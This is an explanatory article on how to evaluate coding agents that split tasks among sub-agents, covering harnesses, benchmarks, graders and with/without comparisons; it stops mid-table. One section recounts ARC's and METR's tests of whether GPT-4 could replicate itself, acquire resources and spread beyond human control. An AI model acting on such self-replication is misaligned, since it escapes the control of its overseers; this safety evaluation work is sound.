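# Agentic coding evaluations: measuring whether models can decompose tasks and delegate subtasks to copies of themselves

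## What sub-agents are and what can be measured about them

A coding agent is a language model that works on programming tasks by using software tools to open and edit files, run commands and read the output. Several commercial coding agents, including OpenAI's Codex, Anthropic's Claude Code and Moonshot's Kimi Code, can also start other agents, called sub-agents, give each one part of the task and combine the results. Sub-agents often run on the same model as the agent that started them, which makes them copies of it. Evaluations of this ability are meant to measure how well a model splits up a programming task and whether splitting it helps.

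### Agents, harnesses and context windows

A language model by itself only turns text into more text. It becomes an agent when a program called the harness (many papers say "scaffold") gives it tools, instructions and limits. *Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks* (Kinniment, Sato and colleagues, 2023) describes the basic loop. The harness sends the model a prompt with a goal and a list of possible actions. The model may write out reasoning, then names an action, such as a shell command. The harness runs the command and appends the action and its output to the prompt. The model reads the updated prompt and picks its next action. The loop repeats until the model reports that the task is finished or the harness stops it.

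Rombaut (2026), in *Inside the Scaffold*, read the source code of 13 open-source coding agents and found that seven still use a plain loop of this kind as their main control structure. Most other features vary widely. For example, the number of tools the model can call ranges from 0 to 37. Rombaut chose not to benchmark the agents because a score reflects not only the harness but also the model, the prompt and incidental settings such as the step limit. The same caution applies to any measurement of sub-agents, because delegation is a harness feature, and a model that delegates in one harness may be unable to do so in another.

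An agent's prompt grows with every step, but a model can read only a limited number of tokens (words or pieces of words) at once. This limit is called its context window. The GPT-4 agents of 2023 had windows of about 32,000 tokens, and the simplest harness dropped the earliest actions when a run went over the limit. Windows have since grown a lot, but long prompts can still cause problems. OpenAI's *Subagents*, a guide to the concepts behind the Codex feature, warns that test logs, stack traces and exploration notes can bury the useful information in a conversation, and that performance degrades as less relevant material piles up. Sub-agents are one remedy, because they do the noisy work in separate conversations and return only summaries. They can also work at the same time on parts of the job that don't depend on one another.

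### One delegation, step by step

*When Sub-Agents Work in Parallel* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) traces every step of a Kimi Code run, including one that went wrong. The agent had 40 minutes to rebuild seqtk, a command-line tool for processing biological sequences. It had the documentation and a reference program, a working executable that it could run and compare with its own version.

The agent that receives the task is the lead agent. This one began alone, trying out the reference program and writing the code that every part would need: a reader for sequence files, a dispatcher that routes each command to the right function, and a build script. After 17.5 minutes, it divided seqtk's 22 subcommands among 20 sub-agents and wrote each of them a brief. In each brief, it named the source files to write, described the shared interface, and told the sub-agent to check its code's output and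 exit status against those of the reference program.

A sub-agent normally starts with an empty conversation, so much depends on the brief, the task message it gets from the lead agent. According to Anthropic's *Create custom subagents*, a new sub-agent in Claude Code receives its own system prompt, the brief, usually the project's standing instruction files, and a snapshot of the repository's state. It does not receive the earlier conversation or the contents of files the lead agent has already read. If the lead agent has discovered how the reference program treats an empty input file, the sub-agent will know this only if the brief or a file in the workspace records it. Claude Code has one exception, the fork, a sub-agent that inherits the whole conversation so far.

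The sub-agent then runs its own loop of tool calls and finishes with a report. In Claude Code, only the report returns to the lead agent's conversation; the tool calls stay in the sub-agent's separate transcript. This saves space in the lead agent's context window, but the lead agent can't directly see how the work went. If a sub-agent reports that its tests pass, the lead agent can accept that or run them again.

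The remaining step is integration, which in programming means getting the separate pieces of code to compile, share data formats and work as one program. The seqtk run never reached this step. All 20 sub-agents started within 11 seconds, and the lead agent waited for all of them to return, assuming a two-hour timeout when the task had 22.5 minutes left. Two sub-agents reported back in time. The deadline cut off the other 18, five of which had already written source files to the shared workspace. The program built but lacked several commands, including `seq`, and passed 92 of 440 tests.

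### A formal version

Ruan, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *AORCHESTRA*, give a compact notation for all this. An environment offers a set of ordinary actions, A_env: shell commands, code edits, web operations. A lead agent that can delegate has a larger set,

A_orch ⊇ A_env ∪ {Delegate(·), Finish(y)}

so at each step it can act in the environment itself, delegate, or finish with the answer y. Systems differ mainly in what goes into the brackets after Delegate. AOrchestra, the research system that Ruan and colleagues built, fills them with a full description of the sub-agent,

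Φ = (I, C, T, M)

where I is the instruction (the objective and what counts as success), C the context that the lead agent selects for it, T the set of tools it may use, and M the model it runs on. The sub-agent returns an observation, typically a short summary of the result, any files it produced, and error messages if it failed. The lead agent's next decision takes that observation into account.

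In this notation, a copy is a sub-agent whose M is the lead agent's own model, and a fork is a sub-agent whose C is the entire conversation. The 20 seqtk sub-agents came from one template and differed mainly in I.

Ruan and colleagues removed the environment actions from AOrchestra's lead agent, leaving it only Delegate and Finish. The lead agents in the three commercial products keep these actions. In the Kimi Code run, for example, the lead agent wrote the shared code itself. A lead agent with its own tools has to decide whether to delegate, and it may reasonably decide not to. A lead agent without them must delegate to get any work done, so a test can examine how it delegates but can't examine its judgment about when to delegate.

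Ruan and colleagues also write down what such a system should maximise:

E[ 1{Success(G)} − λ · Cost(τ) ]

Here G is the user's goal, the term 1{Success(G)} equals 1 if the system reaches it and 0 if not, and τ is the record of the run, whose cost may include tokens, tool calls, time or money. The weight λ expresses how much success one would trade for a unit of cost. It follows that a lead agent with its sub-agents (a team, for short) beats a single agent only if

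p_team − p_single > λ · (c_team − c_single)

with p for the probability of success and c for the average cost. Suppose a single agent succeeds on 40% of tasks at $5 each and a team on 45% at $15 each. The team buys 0.05 extra successes for $10, or one for every $200. Whether that is a good purchase depends on what a solved task is worth to the buyer, and no benchmark can settle that.

### Fixed workflows and delegation the model decides on

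Older systems also split work among several agents, but a developer decided the split in advance. MetaGPT, for instance, assigns agents to roles such as product manager and architect, and they pass work along by a predefined protocol. Li and colleagues call this approach static concurrency. Before the run begins, the developer typically specifies how many agents there are, what each one does and where they wait for one another. This works when the developer can foresee how the task divides, but the natural divisions of a large program often become clear only after someone has started on it.

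In dynamic concurrency, the lead agent decides during the run whether and when to start sub-agents, how many to start, and what to use them for. Codex, Claude Code and Kimi Code each do this differently. Most of the tests in later sections are about dynamic concurrency.

In Codex, the lead agent starts sub-agents as it works, using a call that gives each one a single assignment. The call returns immediately, and the lead agent continues its own work, exchanging messages with the sub-agent as needed. Sub-agents can also start their own sub-agents.

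Claude Code has two mechanisms for running sub-agents. In the simpler one, the lead agent starts them turn by turn through a tool. The other, which Li and colleagues tested, is the dynamic workflow. Anthropic's *Orchestrate subagents at scale with dynamic workflows* explains that the model writes a short JavaScript program for the task, and a separate runtime executes it. In a small example, the script has one sub-agent list all the files in a folder, then starts one more per file to audit it for missing login checks. The script holds the loops, branches and intermediate results, so only the final answer enters the lead agent's context. This mechanism is somewhere between the two types. It is dynamic because the model designs the workflow, but once the script is running, the script determines what happens next.

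Kimi Code's mechanism, AgentSwarm, launches sub-agents in a batch. The lead agent prepares a shared template and a list of assignments, submits them together, waits until every sub-agent is done, and receives one ordered report. The seqtk run failed during this wait.

Li and colleagues measured these designs on 354 tasks per product. The table gives medians. The column for the first start covers only runs that used sub-agents, and the last column gives the share of a run during which at least two sub-agents were active at once.

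| Product | How sub-agents start | Lead agent meanwhile | First start, as share of run | Two or more active |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Codex | One by one, each from its own assignment | Keeps working, exchanges messages | 4.0% | 23.9% |
| Claude Code | In stages, from a script | Leaves coordination to the script | 22.1% | 52.7% |
| Kimi Code | In one batch, from a template | Waits for the whole batch | 26.0% | 15.6% |

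Codex starts sub-agents early because a single assignment needs little planning, whereas a script or a batch requires the lead agent to work out several assignments first. In 24.3% of its runs, Codex started sub-agents but never had two working at once, compared with under 3% for each of the other two products. These differences can't be attributed to the harnesses alone, because Li and colleagues ran each product with its own maker's model (GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 5 and Kimi K3). They did so because developers may train a model to suit its harness, and a substitute could work badly in it.

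Product defaults can also undermine a test. OpenAI's set-up guide, *Subagents*, stated in May 2026 that Codex starts sub-agents only when the user explicitly asks for them, so an evaluator whose prompt doesn't mention sub-agents would unknowingly measure a single agent. The guide also gives a default cap of six open agent threads and one layer of nesting. Claude Code by default allows 20 sub-agents at once and three layers, and lifts the sub-agent cap in the mode that plans workflows automatically.

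Sub-agents may not be copies of the lead agent. Claude Code's general-purpose sub-agent uses the lead agent's model by default, but its built-in search sub-agent may run on Opus when the lead agent runs on Fable, a different Anthropic model. According to OpenAI's concepts guide, Codex may choose a smaller model for quick scans unless the user pins one. To test delegation to copies, evaluators should set every sub-agent to the lead agent's model and confirm it in the logs.

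### Where the question came from

Safety evaluators were among the first to ask whether models can delegate to copies of themselves, before these features existed. OpenAI's *GPT-4 System Card*, a March 2023 document on the model's risks, reports that OpenAI gave the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit research group, early access to test whether GPT-4 could replicate and acquire resources on its own. According to a footnote, ARC put the model in a simple loop in which it could execute code, reason step by step and "delegate to copies of itself". ARC then investigated whether this program, running on a cloud server with a little money and an account for calling a language model, could earn more money, set up copies of itself and make itself more robust.

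"Copies" has two senses in ARC's work. Delegating to a copy means opening a new conversation with the same model, which takes one call to the provider. Setting up a copy means getting the system to run somewhere else, which can involve money, servers and accounts. ARC was worried about models setting up copies of themselves, and it supplied delegation as a tool. Coding evaluations have kept only delegation.

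ARC found that the versions of the model it tested were ineffective at autonomous replication. This result was preliminary because ARC could not fine-tune the model and did not have the final version.

Kinniment and colleagues, from the same evaluation team (by then called METR), explained the reasons for such tests at the end of 2023. They argued that if a system can spread in large numbers outside human control, an assessor has to consider what thousands or millions of copies might do over years, which makes it much harder to set an upper bound on the harm. They also argued that a risk assessment should consider the most capable agent that someone could build from a model, including by improving its harness. Delegation was an obvious way to do this because it let a model with a small context window attempt a task too long for one conversation. An evaluation without delegation could therefore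 have underestimated the model.

The evaluators' harness had a Delegate command that started a new instance of the model, prompted the parent for a message and passed control to the child, which could not see what the parent had done. Only one instance ran at a time, so delegation provided a fresh context window but saved no time. The agents used it poorly. In a run of more than a hundred actions on a simulated phishing task, to which the target had consented, the lead agent asked a sub-agent to research the target but left out the target's university, and the sub-agent researched someone else with the same name. Other messages to sub-agents omitted account credentials, apparently because the model did not grasp that the sub-agent lacked them. The evaluators attributed one failed attempt to install a language model on a server to "inappropriate and poor delegation".

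Kinniment and colleagues also tested GPT-4 in a simpler harness without delegation, but comparing the two agents doesn't show whether delegation helped. The delegating harness added five other commands, including web search and a browser, and any of these could have caused a difference in results.

### Three questions behind one score

ARC's grades recorded whether an agent completed a task. Such grades can't measure how well the agent delegated, although people often read them that way.

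The easiest thing to measure is whether the team finishes the task. The evaluator gives the team a programming task, lets it run to the end and then runs tests hidden from the agents. Results are commonly summarized as a task pass rate, the share of tasks on which every required test passes, or a test pass rate, the average share of tests passed per task. The seqtk run counts as a failure on the first measure and as about 21% on the second. These rates may be all that matters to someone choosing a product, but they are a poor measure of delegation, because the lead agent may have done nearly everything itself and a strong model that never starts a sub-agent can still get the highest score.

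To learn whether a team does better than a single agent, the evaluator has to run the same tasks twice, once with delegation fully disabled. Li and colleagues did this with all three products, keeping the model, prompt, environment and time limit the same, for a total of 2,124 runs. In Claude Code they disabled three separate tools, since any one of them might have let the lead agent start a helper. A pass rate alone does not show whether delegation helped. Codex solved 71 of 100 bug-fixing tasks with sub-agents, but it also solved 71 without them. Runs with the same time limit can still use different numbers of tokens, so a team may do better simply because it used more.

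Neither of these tests isolates how well the lead agent delegates. When the sub-agents are copies, replacing the model changes both the lead agent and the sub-agents, so a better score may reflect better programming by the sub-agents. Sub-agents can also succeed despite a vague brief if they are capable, or fail despite a good one if they are weak. Evaluators can address this by keeping the sub-agents' model fixed and changing only the lead agent's. They can also use the transcripts to score the lead agent's decisions: whether the task called for delegation, whether every part was assigned, whether the briefs contained what the sub-agents needed, and whether the lead agent checked the results.

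By that standard, the lead agent in the seqtk run did some things well. It wrote the shared code before dividing the work, gave every subcommand an owner, and told each sub-agent how to check its results. It also delegated the work with little more than half the time left, then waited for all of it to finish. A reader couldn't infer any of this from the test result alone, which was 92 passed out of 440.

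## Building coding tasks that leave room for delegation

Seqtk suited a team because different agents could write its 22 subcommands at the same time. Many coding tasks can't be divided this way. A benchmark made up of those tasks can't show much about delegation, even if the lead agent is good at it.

### Why bug fixes leave little to divide

SWE-bench, which Jimenez and colleagues introduced in 2023, tests whether a model can resolve real issues (bug reports and feature requests) from open-source projects on GitHub. The agent receives the issue's text and the project's repository from before the fix, and must write a patch. As Gorinova, Shaposhnikov and colleagues explain in *Position* (2026), the patch must make one set of failing tests pass without breaking a second set that already passed. Both sets come from the pull request in which the project's developers made the original fix. SWE-bench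 Verified, a subset from 2024, has 500 tasks that people checked.

A SWE-bench fix usually changes a few lines in one place. *LoopsBench* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2026) puts a SWE-bench reference patch at 33 lines. Li and colleagues compared Codex, Claude Code and Kimi Code on SWE-bench Verified. Without sub-agents, the average task took 4.5 minutes in Codex and 17.5 minutes in Claude Code, the slowest of the three. A lead agent could still ask a sub-agent to search the code or review the patch, but it has no large job to divide and no parts to put back together.

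The tests also favour one way of dividing the code. They come from the original fix, so they rely on its functions and the inputs those functions take. Gorinova and colleagues point out that an agent can fix the bug with a different interface and still fail the tests. This is a drawback in a test of decomposition, where the agent is supposed to choose how to divide the code.

*When Are Parallel Subagents Effective for Coding?* (Lyu, Yin and Zhang, 2026) uses tasks that meet three conditions. Each task requires building a whole repository, so that there is enough work to divide. It also takes hours and has enough hidden tests to track the score every few minutes. Of the four kinds of benchmark the paper considers, only those that ask for a whole program or library meet all three conditions. The paper still excludes Commit0, one of these benchmarks, because its agents can run the tests that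 decide their score and so never have to judge for themselves whether the program is finished.

Size alone doesn't guarantee separable parts, since a large program can be one long chain of dependent steps. The requirement that a task take hours of work is also getting harder to meet. When Lyu and colleagues ran single agents with GPT-5.6 Sol on randomly drawn tasks, the agents stopped after an average of 27 minutes on one benchmark and 39 minutes on the other. Only the extended runs, in which they pushed agents to continue past the point where the agents would have stopped, regularly lasted many hours.

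### Four benchmarks with larger tasks

Four benchmarks come closer to these conditions. *NL2Repo-Bench* (Ding, Long and colleagues, 2025) requires models to write Python libraries. *ProgramBench* (Yang, Lieret and colleagues, 2026) requires them to write a program that behaves like an existing one, which is the task the seqtk team had. LoopsBench (Li, Fang and colleagues) requires months' worth of connected development steps, and *Vibe Code Bench* (Tran, Nashold and colleagues, 2026) requires web applications.

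| Benchmark | What the agent receives | What it must deliver | How the grader works | Tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NL2Repo-Bench | One specification, about 18,800 tokens on average, and an empty workspace | An installable Python library | Runs the original project's own tests, hidden from the agent | 104 |
| ProgramBench | A working executable and its documentation | Source code in any language, plus a build script | Runs hidden tests of the program's behaviour, a median of 770 per task | 200 |
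| LoopsBench | Starting code, a description of every unit to build, and the tests | Code that completes all the units | Runs each unit's tests, and keeps running them as later units arrive | 112 |
| Vibe Code Bench | A short specification in everyday language | A web application that starts and runs | Has a browser agent click through 6 to 23 workflows per application | 100 |

### Choosing the project and fixing the environment

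Evaluators usually build a task from finished software, because the original serves as a known good solution. Ding and colleagues accepted Python projects of 300 to 120,000 lines that had at least ten GitHub stars, recent activity and a test suite that the project passed. They set the upper limit to exclude systems too large for an agent's context window. An evaluator interested in delegation might want to include some of those systems, since one purpose of sub-agents is to handle work that doesn't fit in a single context window. Yang and colleagues require only that a project compile to a standalone program. Their projects range from 212 to 2.7 million lines, with a median of 8,635.

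LoopsBench's tasks come from 57 university course projects, 29 sequences of merged pull requests, and 26 lines of research in which each paper's code builds on earlier work. Every task covers at least two and a half months of original development. Tran and colleagues started from ideas instead of existing code. GPT-5 drafted each specification and its tests, and two product managers revised them. Starting from ideas means the tasks aren't tied to any one original design, but it also leaves no original application for checking the grader.

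An agent may need to write much less code than the original project contains. Among ProgramBench solutions that passed at least 75% of the tests, the median length was 1,173 lines of code, compared with 3,068 for the originals, and 60% of the solutions had three code files or fewer. A model may be able to write in one file what a human team spread over many modules, so large source projects leave room for delegation without requiring it.

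Each task also needs an environment, normally a container, which is an isolated system with fixed versions of all the software. Ding and colleagues ran each project's tests in its container and adjusted the software versions until every test passed, without changing the project's functional code. ProgramBench needs more isolation because the answer is on the agent's machine as an executable file. Yang and colleagues copied the executable into a clean container so that no leftovers from the build could reveal the source code. They also set its permissions so that the agent can run the file but not read it, and cut off internet access.

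### Writing the specification

A specification must state everything the tests check or give the agent a way to find it out. For NL2Repo, annotators used a scanner to list every class and function in the original code, then described each one. They also ran strong agents on the draft tasks, and a senior engineer reviewed the failures to separate faults in the specification from faults in the agents' work. ProgramBench takes a simpler approach and lets the agent run the reference program when the documentation is unclear. Yang and colleagues audited all 200 of its tasks and found no test that used an undocumented option. Tran and colleagues required every tested feature to be stated in the specification or clearly implied to a qualified engineer.

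Benchmarks also differ a lot in how much of the decomposition their specifications leave to the agent. Ding and colleagues describe their tasks as free of scaffolding, yet their instructions tell annotators to include the original's complete directory layout, except for the tests. *Repo0* (2026), a paper on generating repositories, counts this as a strong structural hint. A lead agent could divide the listed files among sub-agents without deciding what the parts should be. LoopsBench provides even more structure, because its descriptions list the units with their relevant files and dependencies, though the lead agent still has to schedule the work and keep it consistent. Vibe Code Bench prescribes the main technologies, and Vals AI's *Do Agent Teams Pay Off?* (2026) notes that the work falls naturally into a database, an API, an interface and deployment. ProgramBench gives no structure, so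 it is the best of the four for testing whether a model can find the parts by itself.

The specification should also include the rules, and a test of agent teams has to make sure every agent receives them. *Scaling Inference-Time Compute with Teams of Coding Agents* (2026) reproduces the ProgramBench instructions, which forbid the agent to look for the source code, wrap the original executable or install the original tool, and warn that a violation counts as a failure. Sub-agents usually see this text only if the lead agent copies it into their briefs. Restrictions built into the container are safer. In Codex, for example, sub-agents run in the same container as the lead agent, so blocking network access there applies to all of them.

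### Hiding the tests and checking the grader

Visible tests make a task much easier. When Ding and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4.5, running in Claude Code, the complete test suite along with the specification, its test pass rate rose from 40.2% to 59.4%, and the number of libraries that passed every test rose from 3 to 18. LoopsBench still shows the agent its tests, withholding only the reference solution and the running score. If the tests are hidden, a lead agent can't simply tell each sub-agent which tests to satisfy, so it has to work out what would count as correct and put that in the brief.

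ProgramBench's projects often lack tests of the whole program, so Yang and colleagues had an agent write them. The agent explored each program's source code and documentation, ran the program on many inputs, and turned the results into tests of printed output, exit codes and files. It kept adding tests to cover lines of code that earlier tests had missed. On a sample of 100 projects, the generated tests covered 79.7% of lines on average, compared with 56.8% for the projects' own tests.

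A grader should pass a good solution and fail a bad one. Yang and colleagues dropped every test that the original program did not pass consistently, and every test that a dummy program passed. The second filter matters because a test that checks only whether the program exits without an error will accept almost anything that runs. Before the team added an automatic check for such weak tests, the dummy passed 18.5% of the tests on average. Afterwards it passed 3.7%, and they deleted those as well.

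Li, Fang and colleagues check each unit in LoopsBench in three ways. The full reference solution must pass all the unit's tests, an empty workspace must pass none, and the parts of the reference solution that cover only the unit's prerequisites must fail at least one. The third check is particularly useful for judging a team, because it confirms that the earlier work alone isn't enough to pass all the unit's tests.

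Vibe Code Bench has no reference solution, so Tran and colleagues compared its browser agent's grading with that of three human reviewers, who agreed with one another on 89% to 94% of individual steps. Claude Sonnet 4.5, the chosen grader, agreed with the reviewers 86.4% of the time, compared with 36.1% for GPT-5.2. Changing the grading model could therefore affect the scores more than adding sub-agents would.

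### Setting limits and rating difficulty

Yang and colleagues allowed six hours and 1,000 steps per run. Agents submitted their work voluntarily in 98.1% of runs, so the limits rarely decided the outcome. Tran and colleagues allowed five hours, and preferred a time limit partly because some harnesses don't report step counts. Steps are also a poor unit for teams, because if 20 sub-agents each take a step at the same moment, the evaluator must decide whether to count one step or 20. If the harness records every agent's tokens, a spending limit avoids this problem and also stops a team from using more tokens in the same time.

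A time limit that is too short can leave a benchmark with nothing to measure. Li and colleagues gave the seqtk team 40 minutes. On their 50 ProgramBench tasks, runs in Claude Code and Kimi Code averaged 39 to 40 minutes and passed under 2% of the tests, with or without sub-agents. Most of these runs probably ran out of time. The seqtk run passed 21%, far above Kimi Code's average. Codex finished in about 25 minutes and passed more than half of the tests.

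Cost also limits how many tasks an evaluator can run. Li and colleagues put the cost of one pass through LoopsBench at $11,354, so they sampled a quarter of the tasks from each of the long benchmarks, keeping the same mix of easy, medium and hard tasks.

Those difficulty labels are based on different measures. Ding and colleagues use the length of the original library, counting it as easy up to 1,500 lines and hard from 4,000. ProgramBench uses length and the number of outside packages the program needs to run. Tran and colleagues rank applications by how well 16 models did on them, so the labels depend on those models, and models improve quickly. The best score on Vibe Code Bench was 61.8% in March 2026. By October, Vals AI had measured 91.5% for a single Claude Opus 5.5 agent at medium effort, which leaves a team of agents at most 8.5 points to gain.

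None of these labels measures how well a task divides. Li and colleagues note that a task can be harder without having more independent parts, because one core component takes more effort or because everything else has to wait for it. LoopsBench shows how well each task divides by including a dependency graph, a map of which units need which others. One task on database query optimisation has 26 units in a single chain, so no two are ever ready at the same time. Another has five assignments with no dependencies between them, so five sub-agents could start immediately. A segment of the ClickHouse database has 817 units, up to 404 of which can be worked on in parallel.

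An evaluator could use such figures to choose some tasks where delegation should help and others where it should not. The figures are probably somewhat optimistic, because Li, Fang and colleagues record a dependency only where the code gives clear evidence of one. They warn that the graph can miss links through configuration files, data formats or the build system.

### How the form of the tests favours one setup

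Even with the same model and harness, teams of agents can look better or worse depending on what the tests call. Lyu and colleagues compared teams with single agents on 30 randomly chosen tasks from each of NL2Repo and ProgramBench, using GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex. They saved the workspace every five minutes and scored each copy, which shows how the score changes during the run as well as where it ends.

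| Tests passed | NL2Repo, single agent | NL2Repo, team | ProgramBench, single agent | ProgramBench, team |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| After 5 minutes | 16.9% | 47.2% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| After 20 minutes | 64.6% | 70.1% | 69.4% | 68.9% |

NL2Repo's tests import the library and call its functions, so each module can earn points by itself as soon as a sub-agent finishes it. ProgramBench's tests run the finished program from the outside, so every test fails until someone has written the file that connects the modules, even if the modules themselves are good. Teams wrote that file at a median of 11.6 minutes, compared with 9.0 for single agents.

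An evaluator who scored both benchmarks at the five-minute mark would report a 30-point lead for teams on NL2Repo and a tie on ProgramBench. Both figures would be correct, but the NL2Repo figure reflects how quickly a team produces working parts, while the ProgramBench figure includes the time it takes to assemble them. ProgramBench is closer to what matters to someone who needs a working program, but it gives no partial credit for good parts that the lead agent never connected. NL2Repo is more lenient, partly because Ding and colleagues changed how the tests run so that a few files that fail to load don't reduce a whole library's score to zero.

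The other two benchmarks also score integration. On Vibe Code Bench, an application that doesn't start fails all its workflows. A single workflow may involve signing up, saving a post and seeing it on another page, so a mismatch between the interface and the database lowers the score even if each works separately. LoopsBench keeps applying a unit's tests after the unit passes, so the score drops if one sub-agent's later change breaks another's finished work.

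### Task pass rate and test pass rate

Task pass rate and test pass rate can differ widely, as in Li and colleagues' results for Codex with GPT-5.4 on ProgramBench. Across 50 tasks, Codex had a task pass rate of 0% both with and without sub-agents, but its test pass rate was 58.3% with them and 53.5% without. The task pass rate therefore doesn't reflect the agent's partial progress or the small improvement that sub-agents appear to bring.

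Most of the gap comes from the number of tests. If a program passes each of n tests with probability p, and the tests are independent, it passes all of them with probability pⁿ. With p = 0.99, it has about a 91% chance of passing all nine tests that Li, Fang and colleagues give for a SWE-bench task, but only about a 0.04% chance of passing all 770 in ProgramBench's median task. An even chance of passing all 770 would require p of about 0.999. These figures exaggerate the effect because real tests aren't independent, and one missing feature tends to make many of them fail at once. Still, a task pass rate on one benchmark is a poor guide to the pass rate on another whose tasks have many more tests.

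Task pass rate hides any difference between a team and a single agent when the tasks are so hard that both score zero. ProgramBench therefore also reports the share of tasks on which at least 95% of tests pass, but in the May 2026 results the best model reached only 3.0%. For one analysis, Li and colleagues had to count a ProgramBench task as successful if any test passed.

Test pass rate gives more information in that situation, but a score of 58% does not mean that 58% of the program works, because a feature with 200 tests counts a hundred times as much as one with two, whatever their importance to users. Yang and colleagues warn that one failed test can reveal a fundamental flaw, and recommend the measure only for comparing models with one another. On a bug-fixing task, an empty patch also gets credit for any tests in the suite that passed before the agent started.

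Vibe Code Bench gives partial credit by scoring an application on the share of its workflows that pass. A workflow passes if at least 90% of its steps succeed. This keeps many easy steps in one workflow from making up for a broken feature in another. Workflows average about ten steps, so a typical one can pass with at most one failed step, and one with nine or fewer passes only if every step succeeds.

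The two measures can rank models differently, so someone who wants finished libraries may pick a different model from someone who wants a good first draft. On NL2Repo, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a higher test pass rate than the older Claude Sonnet 4 in the same harness (39.9% against 37.0%), but it completed three libraries and Sonnet 4 completed five. A difference of two libraries out of 104 may well be due to chance.

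## Running the same tasks with and without sub-agents

Even an impressive demonstration may not show whether a team of agents did better than a single agent would have. Carlini's *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* describes an early 2026 project in which 16 agents running on Claude Opus 4.6 wrote a C compiler from scratch. The project took nearly 2,000 Claude Code sessions over two weeks and cost just under $20,000. The compiler has 100,000 lines, can build a bootable Linux kernel for three types of processor, and passes 99% of most compiler test suites.

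Carlini's compiler project had no lead agent. Each agent worked in its own container, picked a task, and reserved it by adding a small text file to a shared repository. Using multiple agents very likely saved time, since a single agent working through 2,000 sessions at the same pace could have needed up to 32 weeks. But Carlini reports no run in which a single agent had the same tests and budget, so nobody knows whether one agent would have written a worse compiler.

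Extra agents did not always help. When the agents began compiling the Linux kernel, they all hit the same bug, fixed it and overwrote each other's changes. Carlini got them working on separate bugs again by building a new test setup, which compiled most of the kernel with an existing compiler, GCC, and only the remaining files with the new one. The result therefore depended partly on the tests. Carlini designed the project to find the limits of what the model could do, and it doesn't show whether a team of agents is better than a single agent.

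### Switching the sub-agents off

The basic experiment has two conditions, or arms, one with sub-agents and one without. Both use the same model, task prompt, container, limits, grader and reasoning effort, a setting that controls how much the model reasons before it acts.

Turning sub-agents off can require changing more than one setting. Li and colleagues had to disable two options in Codex and the three tools in Claude Code. In some of Lyu and colleagues' single-agent runs, Codex still had the sub-agent tool and lacked only permission to use it, but they confirmed that no sub-agent had started. Both arms should also use the same version of the product. Lyu and colleagues used a newer version of Codex with a different default effort in their later experiments, so they compared arms only within the same version.

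Running both arms on the same tasks lets evaluators compare results task by task. Codex, for example, solved 71 SWE-bench Verified tasks in each arm, of which 62 were solved in both and nine only in that arm. Li and colleagues take the tasks solved only with sub-agents as a sign that sub-agents can expand what a product can do. One run per arm can't establish that, because two single-agent runs would also solve somewhat different tasks. On ProgramBench, Lyu and colleagues found that two runs of the same setup on the same task differed by about 7 points on average. A second single-agent run would show how many of the nine successes unique to sub-agents come from luck.

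### Allowing, telling or forcing the lead agent to delegate

The two arms have to differ in what the lead agent hears about delegation, and the wording determines which question the experiment answers.

Lyu and colleagues' main comparison lets the lead agent delegate but doesn't require it to. They added one sentence to the task, which tells the agent to delegate independent parts "when useful" and lets it decide how many sub-agents to use and how to divide the work. This measures what users get when they turn delegation on, including the effect of any bad decisions about when to delegate.

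The difference between the arms may then be small just because the lead agent rarely delegates. Suppose it delegates on a share d of the tasks and gains Δ points on average there, while the permission changes nothing on the other tasks. The average difference is

d × Δ

so a gain of 15 points on three tasks out of ten appears as 4.5 points. Something close to this happened when Lyu and colleagues ran Claude Code with Opus 5.5 on ten random ProgramBench tasks. The lead agent started 4 to 13 sub-agents on four of the tasks. On three of those, the team finished 12.6 to 18.6 points ahead of the single agent, and on the fourth both scored above 99%. On the other six tasks, the lead agent started at most two sub-agents and the arms finished within 2 points of each other. The average gain was 4.7 points, which describes none of the ten tasks well.

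Given the same sentence permitting delegation, two other models, Grok 4.6 and MiniMax-M3, never delegated on the two tasks they attempted, so their "team" runs were effectively single-agent runs. An evaluator who allows delegation should therefore report how often it happened. Runs that delegated should be compared with the single agent's run on the same task. Comparing their average score with that of the runs that didn't delegate would be misleading, because Opus 5.5 delegated on hard tasks, where scores tend to be lower anyway.

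Vals AI told its lead agents to split the work into independent parts, delegate each part, then integrate and verify the result. This tests whether a team helps when the model does divide the work, and it makes sense for tasks with obvious parts. But the single agents received no matching advice to verify their work, so some of a team's gain could come from the advice rather than from the sub-agents.

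One way to check how much of a team's lead comes from its instructions is to give a single agent equivalent advice. *Scaling Inference-Time Compute with Teams of Coding Agents* compares each team with a single agent under the same guidance on all 200 ProgramBench tasks. Lyu and colleagues tried this on one task, the diff viewer delta. Their team had a strongly worded instruction to divide the program into modules and test each one, and they gave the same instruction to a single agent without sub-agents. The instruction accounted for at most a quarter of the team's lead after four hours.

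AOrchestra forces the lead agent to delegate by removing its other tools. This ensures there is delegation to study, even with a model that would otherwise avoid it, but the results are a poor guide to whether a user should enable sub-agents.

Small changes to the prompt can affect scores as much as using sub-agents. In *Scaling Inference-Time Compute with Teams of Coding Agents*, some lead agents had to wait for each sub-agent to finish, and others could keep working in the meantime. With a minimal prompt, the teams whose lead agent kept working scored about 6 points lower. Their lead agents often acted on partial results or ended the task before the sub-agents had finished. The gap closed with a longer prompt that instructed the lead agent to collect every report first.

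Li and colleagues used each product's own mechanism and default settings, so how much the setup encouraged delegation varied by product. Claude Code, for instance, ran in a mode that plans workflows automatically. The results show the overall effect of each product's sub-agent mode, but not how much of it came from the mode's instructions and how much from the extra agents.

### Results for 354 tasks in three products

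Li and colleagues' 2,124 runs cost $20,780 at standard prices. They used SWE-bench Verified, NL2Repo, ProgramBench, LoopsBench and RepoZero. RepoZero's tasks require rebuilding Python packages in JavaScript and C interfaces in Rust. The table shows task pass rates first without sub-agents, then with them.

| Benchmark | Tasks | Codex | Claude Code | Kimi Code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 100 | 71.0% → 71.0% | 83.0% → 59.0% | 77.0% → 59.0% |
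| RepoZero | 150 | 40.0% → 40.7% | 42.7% → 26.7% | 37.3% → 38.7% |
| NL2Repo | 26 | 34.6% → 57.7% | 57.7% → 65.4% | 57.7% → 46.2% |
| ProgramBench | 50 | 0.0% → 0.0% | 0.0% → 0.0% | 0.0% → 0.0% |
| LoopsBench | 28 | 21.4% → 25.0% | 7.1% → 21.4% | 25.0% → 25.0% |

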